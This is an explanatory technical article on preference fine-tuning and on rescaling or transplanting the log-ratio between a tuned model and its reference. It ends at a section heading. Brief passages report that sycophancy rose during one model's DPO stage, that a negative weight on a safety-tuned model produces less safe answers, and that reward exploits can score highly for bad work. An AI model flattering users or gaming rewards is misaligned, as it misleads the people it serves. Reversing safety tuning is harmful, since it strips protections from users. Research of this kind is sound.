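# Rescaling and transplanting preference fine-tuning with the log-ratio between a tuned model and its reference

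## Background: preference fine-tuning and the log-ratio it leaves behind

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training large language models in which developers collect pairs of responses, each labeled with which response is better, and adjust the model to produce the better kind more often. This changes the probability of every response the model could give. The log-ratio of a response is the logarithm of its probability after fine-tuning minus the logarithm of its probability before. It is positive if fine-tuning made the response more likely and negative if less likely.

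Multiplying the log-ratio by a number above or below 1 should strengthen or weaken the tuning. Adding it to a different model's log-probabilities should have the effect of tuning that model in the same way. Both operations use only the outputs of existing models and need no further training. They follow from an exact formula for the ideal result of preference fine-tuning. Real training only roughly reaches that ideal, so the practical question is how closely these operations match retraining.

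In what follows, the reference model is the model before the tuning in question, and the tuned model is the same model afterwards.

### How a model gives a response its probability

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and any text after it, the model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

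Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. Subtracting the reference model's logits from the tuned model's therefore gives each token's log-ratio, up to a constant shared by the whole vocabulary.

To write a response, the model draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

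$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If tuning makes each of 200 tokens 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about seven times more likely.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated facts and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training,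 gives his name and dates in office, then stops.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate them, with the same next-token objective as before. This teaches the model the format of question and answer, but the examples contain no information about which of two acceptable answers is better.

Preference fine-tuning supplies that comparison. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early application to language models. The researchers had people pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to push a version of GPT-2 toward continuations that the reward model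 scored highly. For writing in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text over the original's 86% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the newer method, known as DPO, which trains the model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Training recipes have since grown longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, adds a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model when a program finds its work correct, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer or running software tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as separate stages in that order. By 2026, according to Lambert, several developers were also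 training specialist models and then combining their skills in one final model through on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on text it generated itself while other models score each token.

Because log-ratios add, the log-ratio of a finished chat model against its base model is the sum of the log-ratios of every training stage in between. Isolating the preference stage requires the checkpoints from just before and just after it. Even then, the log-ratio includes the stage's side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during its DPO stage and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. Amplifying or copying that stage's log-ratio would probably amplify or copy the sycophancy too.

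### The objective and its ideal solution

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a language model trained to maximize its score without limit will produce responses that score well but read badly, a problem called over-optimization. A second problem would remain even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model maximizing reward alone ends up putting all its probability on the single best response, or on a few tied for best, and so loses the variety of the original model.

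RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a given prompt, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and in this formula it equals the average log-ratio over responses generated by the tuned model. The regularization strength $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to its reference but leaves less room to increase reward.

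If $\pi$ may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by the normalizer $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing this sum is infeasible for a real language model because there are too many possible responses.

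The proof is short. Substituting the solution back into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the one best choice.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the ideal tuned model is the posterior. On this view, the penalty makes the target a full distribution over responses, so it is more than a safeguard added to reinforcement learning. The result was already known in control theory, and it applies beyond chat. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, to imitate reinforcement learning on agents whose weights are inaccessible.

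### Getting the reward back from the probabilities

The formula for $\pi^*$ also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. To illustrate both directions, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, $\beta$ is 1, and all logarithms are natural.

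| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.154$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the tuned probabilities. Response C has the highest reward but does not become the most likely response, because it started from a low probability and the penalty discourages large changes from the reference model. Leaving the reference model unchanged would give an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, for an objective of 0.5. Putting all the probability on C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for an objective of −0.30. The tuned distribution has an expected reward of about 1.06 and a penalty of about 0.30. Its objective, 0.77, is the logarithm of $Z$,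 as the proof requires.

Now suppose that someone has the two sets of probabilities but has never seen the rewards. The log-ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. They are spaced 1 apart, as the rewards were, and adding 0.77 to each recovers 0, 1 and 2. Finding that constant requires knowing $Z$, but for most purposes the constant makes no difference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they lead to the same ideal tuned model and predict the same human choices between responses.

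DPO relies on that cancellation. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, the probability of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In the example, people would choose C over B about 73% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues replaced each reward in that model with $\beta$ times a log-ratio. The uncomputable normalizer canceled because both responses answer the same prompt, leaving a formula with only the language model's own probabilities. Training then adjusts the model until the recorded choices become likely. A DPO-trained model therefore contains a reward function in the form of its log-ratio, which is usually called the implicit reward when read this way.

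The log-ratio can also be read as a reward for models that no one trained on rewards. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, note that any fine-tuned model is the ideal solution for some reward, because one can define the reward as $\beta$ times the model's log-ratio. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the reward corresponds to anything the developers wanted.

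### Two uses, and the reasons for wanting them

Rescaling multiplies a model's own log-ratio by a scaling factor $\lambda$ to imitate training with a regularization strength of $\beta/\lambda$. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. It is attractive because developers must choose $\beta$ before training, when they cannot yet see its effect. The model barely changes if $\beta$ is too high, and over-optimizes the reward and loses coherence or drifts off topic if it is too low. Developers usually train several models and compare them, but the range to search is wide. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5. Even with the same $\beta$, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different distances from the reference model, and in some experiments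 they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen distance.

Repeated training takes a lot of computation. Lambert quotes the Olmo 3 developers, who report that one sweep over learning rates in the DPO stage of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. A later extension of the reinforcement learning stage ran for 21 days on 224 GPUs. Lambert estimates that developing such a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs.

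Transplanting adds the log-ratio of a source pair of models, usually small, to a different target model, usually large. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains the idea by noting that a tuned model's logits equal the base model's logits plus the difference between the two. When the large model has no tuned version, one can use the difference from a small model that does. Mitchell and colleagues proposed this in 2023 to study what a model learns in pretraining and what it learns in fine-tuning, and to save computation. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, gave another reason. Users can't tune a model directly if the company that owns it keeps the weights private, but they can still shift its next-token scores if the company reveals enough of them.

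The arithmetic is older than the reward-based explanation of it. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 less toxic without retraining it. They fine-tuned one copy on non-toxic internet comments, the "expert", and another on toxic comments, the "anti-expert". At each step they subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by 2, and added it to the original model's logits. Over 25 continuations of a harmless prompt, the chance of at least one toxic result fell from 52% to about 13%. The text became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, but human raters judged it equally fluent. The same two fine-tuned copies also worked on a small version of GPT-3, lowering the chance of at least one toxic result from about 52% to 11%, even though the researchers could see only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

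DExperts contrasts two models tuned in opposite directions, whereas a transplant contrasts a tuned model with its own reference. Liu and colleagues also justified the method differently, describing it as a product of experts in which a token scores well only if the original model and the expert assign it high probability and the anti-expert does not. They chose the multiplier based on the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, and did not connect it to a regularization strength.

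## What the derivation proves and what it assumes

The formula for the ideal tuned model yields both rescaling and transplanting in a few lines. Applying the results to real models requires several further assumptions about training.

### Rescaling

Write $\pi_\beta$ for the ideal tuned model at regularization strength $\beta$. Changing the strength to $\beta/\lambda$ replaces $r/\beta$ in the formula with $\lambda r/\beta$:

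$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]^{\lambda}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "equal up to a factor that depends only on the prompt", and that factor is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward in the square brackets may be unknown, but the rearranged formula for the reward shows that its exponential equals $Z(x)\,\pi_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Substituting this gives

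$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,Z(x)\right]^{\lambda}$$

Since $Z(x)^\lambda$ depends only on the prompt, it can join the omitted factor. What remains is the result that Liu and colleagues derived when they proposed rescaling:

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_\beta^{\,\lambda}$$

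The right-hand side is a geometric mixture, meaning a product of two distributions raised to powers that sum to 1. The ideal models for all regularization strengths are therefore mixtures of the same two models and differ only in $\lambda$. Neither the reward nor $\beta$ appears in the final expression, so someone with only the two models can compute it. In logarithms, the expression is the reference model's log-probability plus $\lambda$ times the log-ratio.

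### Transplanting

Transplanting keeps the reward and the regularization strength but changes the model that the penalty refers to. If $\pi_{\mathrm{target}}$ takes the place of the reference model, the ideal tuned model is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{target}}\exp(r/\beta)$. The same substitution as before turns this into

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

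The ratio comes entirely from the source pair. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate its effect with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A small base model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two possible places. The small tuned model shifts probability from the year to the places but doesn't favor the correct one. A large base model favors the correct place but also gives probability to the year. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio makes the year less likely and leaves the correct place as the most likely answer.

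The table continues the example of three possible responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. It adds a target model that already gives response C a probability of 0.5.

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Tuned ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Rescaled, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
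| Target model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Target model plus log-ratio | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

Response B gains probability up to $\lambda = 1$ and then loses it, because C's higher reward counts for more as the penalty weakens. With a very large $\lambda$, nearly all the probability would go to C. In the last row, C gets much more probability than in the tuned source model, although the reward is the same, because the target model gave C more probability to begin with.

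### Adding several log-ratios

Suppose developers have tuned one reference model separately for several rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, all with the same $\beta$, and now want the model that a weighted sum of those rewards would have produced. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the log-ratios add with the same weights:

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\prod_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha_k} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_k \alpha_k}\;\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_k^{\,\alpha_k}$$

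Liu and colleagues derive this in an appendix. If the weights add up to 1, the reference model drops out, and the result is a weighted geometric mean of the tuned models. Suppose the three-response example has a second tuned model, trained on a reward of 2 for B and 0 for A and C. Its probabilities are about 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. With equal weights, the combined probability of each response is the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two tuned models, normalized. This gives about 0.27, 0.61 and 0.12, which is exactly the ideal result of training on the average of the two rewards.

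Weights can also be negative. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combined one model tuned toward better answers with another tuned toward safer ones. As they lowered the safety model's weight from 0 to −4, raising the other model's weight to keep the sum at 1, the harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.26 to −14.88, which shows that a model tuned for safety can also be used to produce less safe answers.

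When a user doesn't know the right weights, *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) estimates them by scoring a small set of responses with the new reward and finding the combination of existing log-ratios that best predicts the scores.

### An identity that cannot fail

The derivation does not show that the arithmetic matches retraining. As Mitchell and colleagues noted, any fine-tuned model is optimal for the reward that its own log-ratio defines. This holds for any choice of $\beta$, since the reward scales with $\beta$, and it would hold even for a model trained on randomly shuffled preference labels. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) state the point as a proposition in *Portable Reward Tuning* and call it "somewhat obvious". Once a convention fixes each reward's arbitrary constant, every fine-tuned model corresponds to exactly one reward.

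The identity holds regardless of how training went. It guarantees that a rescaled model is ideal for a reward of $\lambda$ times the log-ratio, and that a transplanted model is ideal for the source pair's log-ratio with the target model as anchor. To conclude that another training run would have produced the same model, one must also assume that the original training used the log-ratio as its reward, at the same strength, and that the new run would too.

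### Premise: training reached the optimum

The formula describes the best of all possible distributions. A real network can represent only some of them, and developers usually stop training before it reaches the best of those. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes training every model with reinforcement learning for between 200 and 400 iterations, using results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Mitchell and colleagues used chat models from this family as source pairs.

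In the best case, stopping early has the same effect as a larger $\beta$. Suppose training in the three-response example had stopped at 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, the distribution for $\lambda = 0.5$. Doubling that model's log-ratio would only give 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the result of finishing the original run. Halving $\beta$ and training to the end would give 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

Early stopping can also distort the relative sizes of the log-ratios. In a toy model with one adjustable logit per response, the first step of reinforcement learning changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, here 0.5. The penalty has no effect yet because the model still equals its reference. The change is proportional to 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.30 for A, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B, and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for C. C has twice B's reward, but its logit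 rises by the same amount because the model rarely produces it. If training stopped there, B and C would have the same log-ratio, and no scaling factor could separate them.

DPO has a similar problem when one response beats another in every comparison of the two in the data. The training loss then keeps falling as the gap between their log-ratios grows, so the gap has no finite optimum, and its size depends on how long training ran as well as on $\beta$.

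### Premise: one fixed reward and a known penalty

Supervised fine-tuning has neither a reward nor a KL penalty, yet many tests of transplanting use it. Two of the three model families in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. Their Vicuna models, for example, were trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues extend their theory to such models by assuming that supervised fine-tuning implicitly optimizes some underlying reward with a KL penalty.

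By the triviality argument, such a reward always exists, but it may change when the starting model does. With enough data, capacity and time, supervised fine-tuning would bring any model to the distribution of its training examples. Suppose the examples in the three-response problem follow the tuned distribution of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Fully tuning the target model on them would give that same distribution, whereas transplanting gives 0.04, 0.17 and 0.78. Transplanting can therefore match supervised fine-tuning only if training stops short of the optimum, while the model still resembles its starting point. Rescaling is also harder to interpret for supervised fine-tuning, which has no $\beta$ to change.

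Reinforcement learning does have a reward, but many recipes standardize it during training. *Llama 2* reports "whitening" the reward scores, a form of standardization, partly to balance them against the KL penalty. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, standardizes within each prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this process settles. For large groups, the final model satisfies

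$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - \dfrac{r(x,y) - \bar r}{\beta\,\sigma}}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. The effective regularization strength is $\beta\sigma$, which shrinks as the model concentrates on fewer responses. The exponential has also disappeared, because GRPO's estimate of the KL penalty has a different gradient from the penalty itself.

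The rescaling rule no longer holds without the exponential form. For example, a question might have one right and one wrong answer, equally likely under the reference model. By Vojnovic and Yun's formula, GRPO with $\beta = 1$ raises the right answer's probability to about 85%, and retraining with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise it to about 95% (odds of 18 to 1). Doubling the first model's log-ratio gives 97% instead (34 to 1). At $\beta = 0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's training library, the right answer always ends up above 99.8% from any nonzero starting probability. They also show that the solution returns to essentially the exponential form if training subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation and uses the ordinary KL penalty.

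Losing the reward's scale matters when combining several tuned models. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that GRPO and DPO both discard it, since DPO records only which response won. A model retrained on a combined reward therefore moves about as far from its reference as a model trained on any single reward. The weighted average of the existing models' log-ratios is smaller, because they partly cancel. In experiments with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this average underestimated the strength of the retrained models. Multiplying it by a factor that restored its typical size let it recover more of the retrained models' reward gain, between 83% and 100%. When training had used learned reward models and a different algorithm, with the KL penalty inside the reward, the average already recovered between 78% and 108% without rescaling.

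The method loses its basis if the models are trained without a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rewards and four responses, A, B, C and D. The first reward gives 1 to A and −1 to B, and the second does the reverse. Of C and D, one scores ½ on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, training on the first reward puts all the probability on A, and training on the second puts it all on B. The best response for the average of the two rewards is whichever of C and D scores ½, but the two tuned models are the same in either case, so no way of combining them can identify it. A KL penalty prevents this by keeping some probability on every response that the reference model could produce. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in practice may omit the penalty.

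### Premise: the target model would have learned from the same reward

Transplanting requires the log-ratio to describe both the source model's training and the training that the target model would have received, at the same regularization strength. This can fail even within one model family. *Llama 2* reports $\beta = 0.01$ for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. If everything else had matched the theory, imitating the 70-billion-parameter chat model would have required doubling the log-ratio between the small tuned model and its reference. Mitchell and colleagues added that log-ratio unscaled. It also included the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

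Chijiwa and colleagues bound the effect of changing the anchor. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most $\varepsilon$, and no response's exponentiated reward is too far above the average, then the KL divergence between the two resulting tuned models is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This makes transplanting safe between near-identical models, such as two minor versions. The bound is less useful when the target is ten times larger, since people use larger models to get different responses. The theorem compares the transplanted model with the tuned source model, so it doesn't show that the transplanted model resembles a directly tuned target. Direct tuning may teach the larger model something that a small one could not learn.

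### Premise: the log-ratio is meaningful on unfamiliar responses

The formula multiplies the target model's probability by the source pair's ratio for every response, including responses that both source models would almost never write. Suppose the small reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million and the small tuned model gives it one in a hundred thousand. The log-ratio is 2.3, almost twice that of the best response in the example. Reinforcement learning would probably never have sampled this response, so its log-ratio would be a side effect of training on other text, not the result of a reward. If a larger model often writes this response, transplanting would make it ten times more likely before normalization. Rescaling with a large $\lambda$ carries a similar risk, because it can move probability toward responses that were rare during training.

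Whether log-ratios judge such responses sensibly depends on how the networks generalize, which is a matter for measurement.

### The reply that approximate optimality is enough

Some defenders of the arithmetic have proved bounds on how much small violations of its premises can worsen the result. Shi and colleagues consider source models that have not reached their optima. Suppose each model's log-probability for every response is within $L$ of the ideal value, and the KL divergence from the reference model to each actual or ideal tuned model is at most $C$. The combined model's objective falls short of the best possible value by at most $2e^{C}L$. They argue that $C$ is small in practice because the penalty and early stopping keep tuned models near the reference.

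That defense is weaker than it looks, because early stopping keeps $C$ small but can make $L$ large. A model that has barely moved may be far from its optimum. The error must also be small for every response, including those not seen in training. Errors accumulate over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token in the same direction adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound grows exponentially with $C$, and is almost 300 times $L$ when $C$ is 5.

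Hamidieh and colleagues start from the rewards that the log-ratios actually represent, so they don't need to assume that the source models are near their optima. They ask how closely a combination of these rewards matches the reward of interest. If the mismatch, apart from a constant for each prompt, is at most $\varepsilon$ for every response, the KL divergence between the combined model and the ideal one is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta^2)$. A mismatch of a tenth of $\beta$ therefore limits the divergence to 0.005. They also show that when mismatches are small, the divergence depends mainly on how much they vary among responses that the combined model tends to write. Errors on responses that it almost never writes therefore matter little, unless the mismatch is very large, as it could be for an exploit that earns a high reward for bad work. Such a response can dominate the divergence even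 if it never appears in the sample used to check the fit.

These bounds apply to whole responses and exclude the additional error from generating text one token at a time. They also measure the distance to an ideal model, whereas a developer wants to know the distance to a real retrained one, which falls short of the ideal too. The arithmetic could match retraining better or worse than the theory suggests, depending on whether both fall short in the same way. When Liu and colleagues proposed rescaling, they expected the performance of rescaled and retrained models to rise and fall together closely enough to guide the choice of $\beta$, though not to match perfectly. They tested this by training the models and comparing them.

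## From whole responses to single tokens: the approximation in every decoder

The formulas for rescaling and transplanting apply to complete responses, and their normalizers are infeasible to compute because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens. Practical samplers instead apply the formulas to one token at a time, which produces a somewhat different distribution.

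### The per-token decoder

At each step, the sampler runs the reference model and the tuned model on the prompt and the text so far. It then uses the formula with next-token probabilities in place of whole-response probabilities. Because logits are log-probabilities up to a shared constant, the result is a softmax of combined logits, as Liu and colleagues showed when they proposed rescaling:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}(\,\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left[(1-\lambda)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\,h_{\mathrm{tuned}}\right]$$

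Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $h_{\mathrm{tuned}}$ are the two models' logits. For transplanting, the expression in the brackets becomes $h_{\mathrm{target}} + h_{\mathrm{tuned}} - h_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Rescaling runs two models, which doubles the time and memory of ordinary sampling, and transplanting runs three.

The softmax divides by a sum at every step. In rescaling, this local normalizer is

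$$Z_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The exact distribution skips these divisions and divides once, at the end, by a global constant $Z$. Hamidieh and colleagues give the resulting relation between the two:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{tok}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z}$$

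The decoder gives too little probability, compared with the exact distribution, to responses whose local normalizers have a large product, and too much to the others. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a local normalizer equals 1 wherever tuning left the next-token probabilities unchanged, and exceeds 1 everywhere else. Relative to the decoder, the exact distribution therefore favors responses with tokens at which tuning changed those probabilities a lot. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the normalizers are at most 1 and the effect reverses.

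### A two-step example

Suppose a response consists of a first token, A or B, followed by an ending. The reference model chooses each first token with probability 0.5. After A, it writes a good ending with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.9. The exponentiated reward is 9 for the good ending, 1 for the bad one, and 1.8 for every ending after B. Let $\beta$ be 1.

The average exponentiated reward after A is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, the same as after B. Ideal tuning therefore keeps the probability of A as the first token at 0.5, but raises the probability of the good ending after A from 0.1 to 0.5.

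Now take $\lambda = 2$, which should imitate training with $\beta = 0.5$. This squares the exponentiated rewards. The average after A becomes 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, and the average after B becomes 3.24. The exact probability of A is 9/(9 + 3.24), or 0.735. The per-token decoder can't produce this probability, because the first token's log-ratio is zero and stays zero when doubled.

| | Probability of A | Probability of the good ending after A |
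|---|---|---|
| Reference ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tuned ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.472 | 0.25 |
| Decoder, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Exact, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.735 | 0.9 |
| Decoder, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In both cases, the decoder gets the ending right but the first token wrong, because it omits the local normalizers. At $\lambda = 2$, the normalizer is 2.78 after A and 1 after B, so the exact odds of A are 2.78 times the decoder's.

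The error is moderate in this example. On the training objective with $\beta = 0.5$, the original tuned model scores 0.72, the decoder 0.84 and the exact distribution 0.91. The decoder therefore gets about two-thirds of the improvement that the exact distribution would give.

### Log-ratios as advantages

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, analyzed text generation as a sequence of decisions, one per token, which explains where the error comes from. Their analysis uses the soft value of an unfinished response, which is the reward the ideal tuned model can expect from that point on, minus the KL penalty it will still incur. If the reward arrives only when the response is complete, the soft value of an unfinished response $s$ works out to

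$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The expectation is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. At the optimum, the log-ratio of a token $a$ is the value after the token minus the value before it, divided by $\beta$:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{V_\beta(s, a) - V_\beta(s)}{\beta}$$

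The numerator is the token's soft advantage, or how much the token improves the response's prospects. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this with a DPO model they had trained to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios identified the tokens with the two errors, while the other tokens kept similar values. The model had learned this from comparisons of whole summaries, with no labels on individual words. The example is hand-picked, and they call the evidence qualitative.

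The value is nonlinear in $\beta$, approaching the reference model's average reward as $\beta$ becomes very large and the best reward the reference model has any chance of getting as $\beta$ becomes very small. In the example, the average reward is 0.22 after A and 0.59 after B. At $\beta = 1$, both values are 0.59. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value after A rises to 1.10, while the value after B stays at 0.59 because all of B's endings have the same reward. Multiplying the log-ratio by $\lambda$ corrects the division by $\beta$ but keeps the values computed at the old $\beta$.

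Values also depend on the reference model, so transplanting introduces an error even though $\beta$ stays the same. Suppose a larger target model also starts with A or B equally often, but writes the good ending after A with probability 0.6. The exact transplant gives A a probability of 0.763. The decoder again gives 0.5, because it takes the first token's advantage from a small model that rarely writes the good ending. Rafailov and colleagues describe transplanting this way, as adding the small model's advantage to the large model's log-probabilities. The decoder therefore gives too little probability to openings that only a strong model could finish well.

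Researchers have studied the same discrepancy in power sampling, which raises each whole response's probability to a power so that a single model produces its most likely responses more often. The arithmetic is the same, with log-probabilities in place of log-ratios. The per-token version is low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each next-token distribution separately. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two differ. The sequence-level version gives more weight to tokens with a few very likely continuations, while low temperature gives more weight to tokens with several unlikely ones. The choice between A and B has the same structure.

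### When the decoder is exact

The decoder matches the exact distribution only if the product of the local normalizers is the same for every possible response. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof for power sampling, and the algebra carries over. Several cases meet the condition:

- With $\lambda = 0$ or $\lambda = 1$, the decoder returns the reference model or the tuned model, and every local normalizer is 1.
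- If the response is a single token, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test, the local normalizer is also the global one. For the same reason, the last choice in a longer response is correct given everything before it.
- If tuning changed only the first token's probabilities, every later normalizer is 1.
- If each token's probabilities are independent of the earlier tokens, in both models, the normalizers are the same for all responses of a given length.

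Language models choose tokens based on what came before, so outside the first two cases the decoder is only approximate.

### A direct measurement

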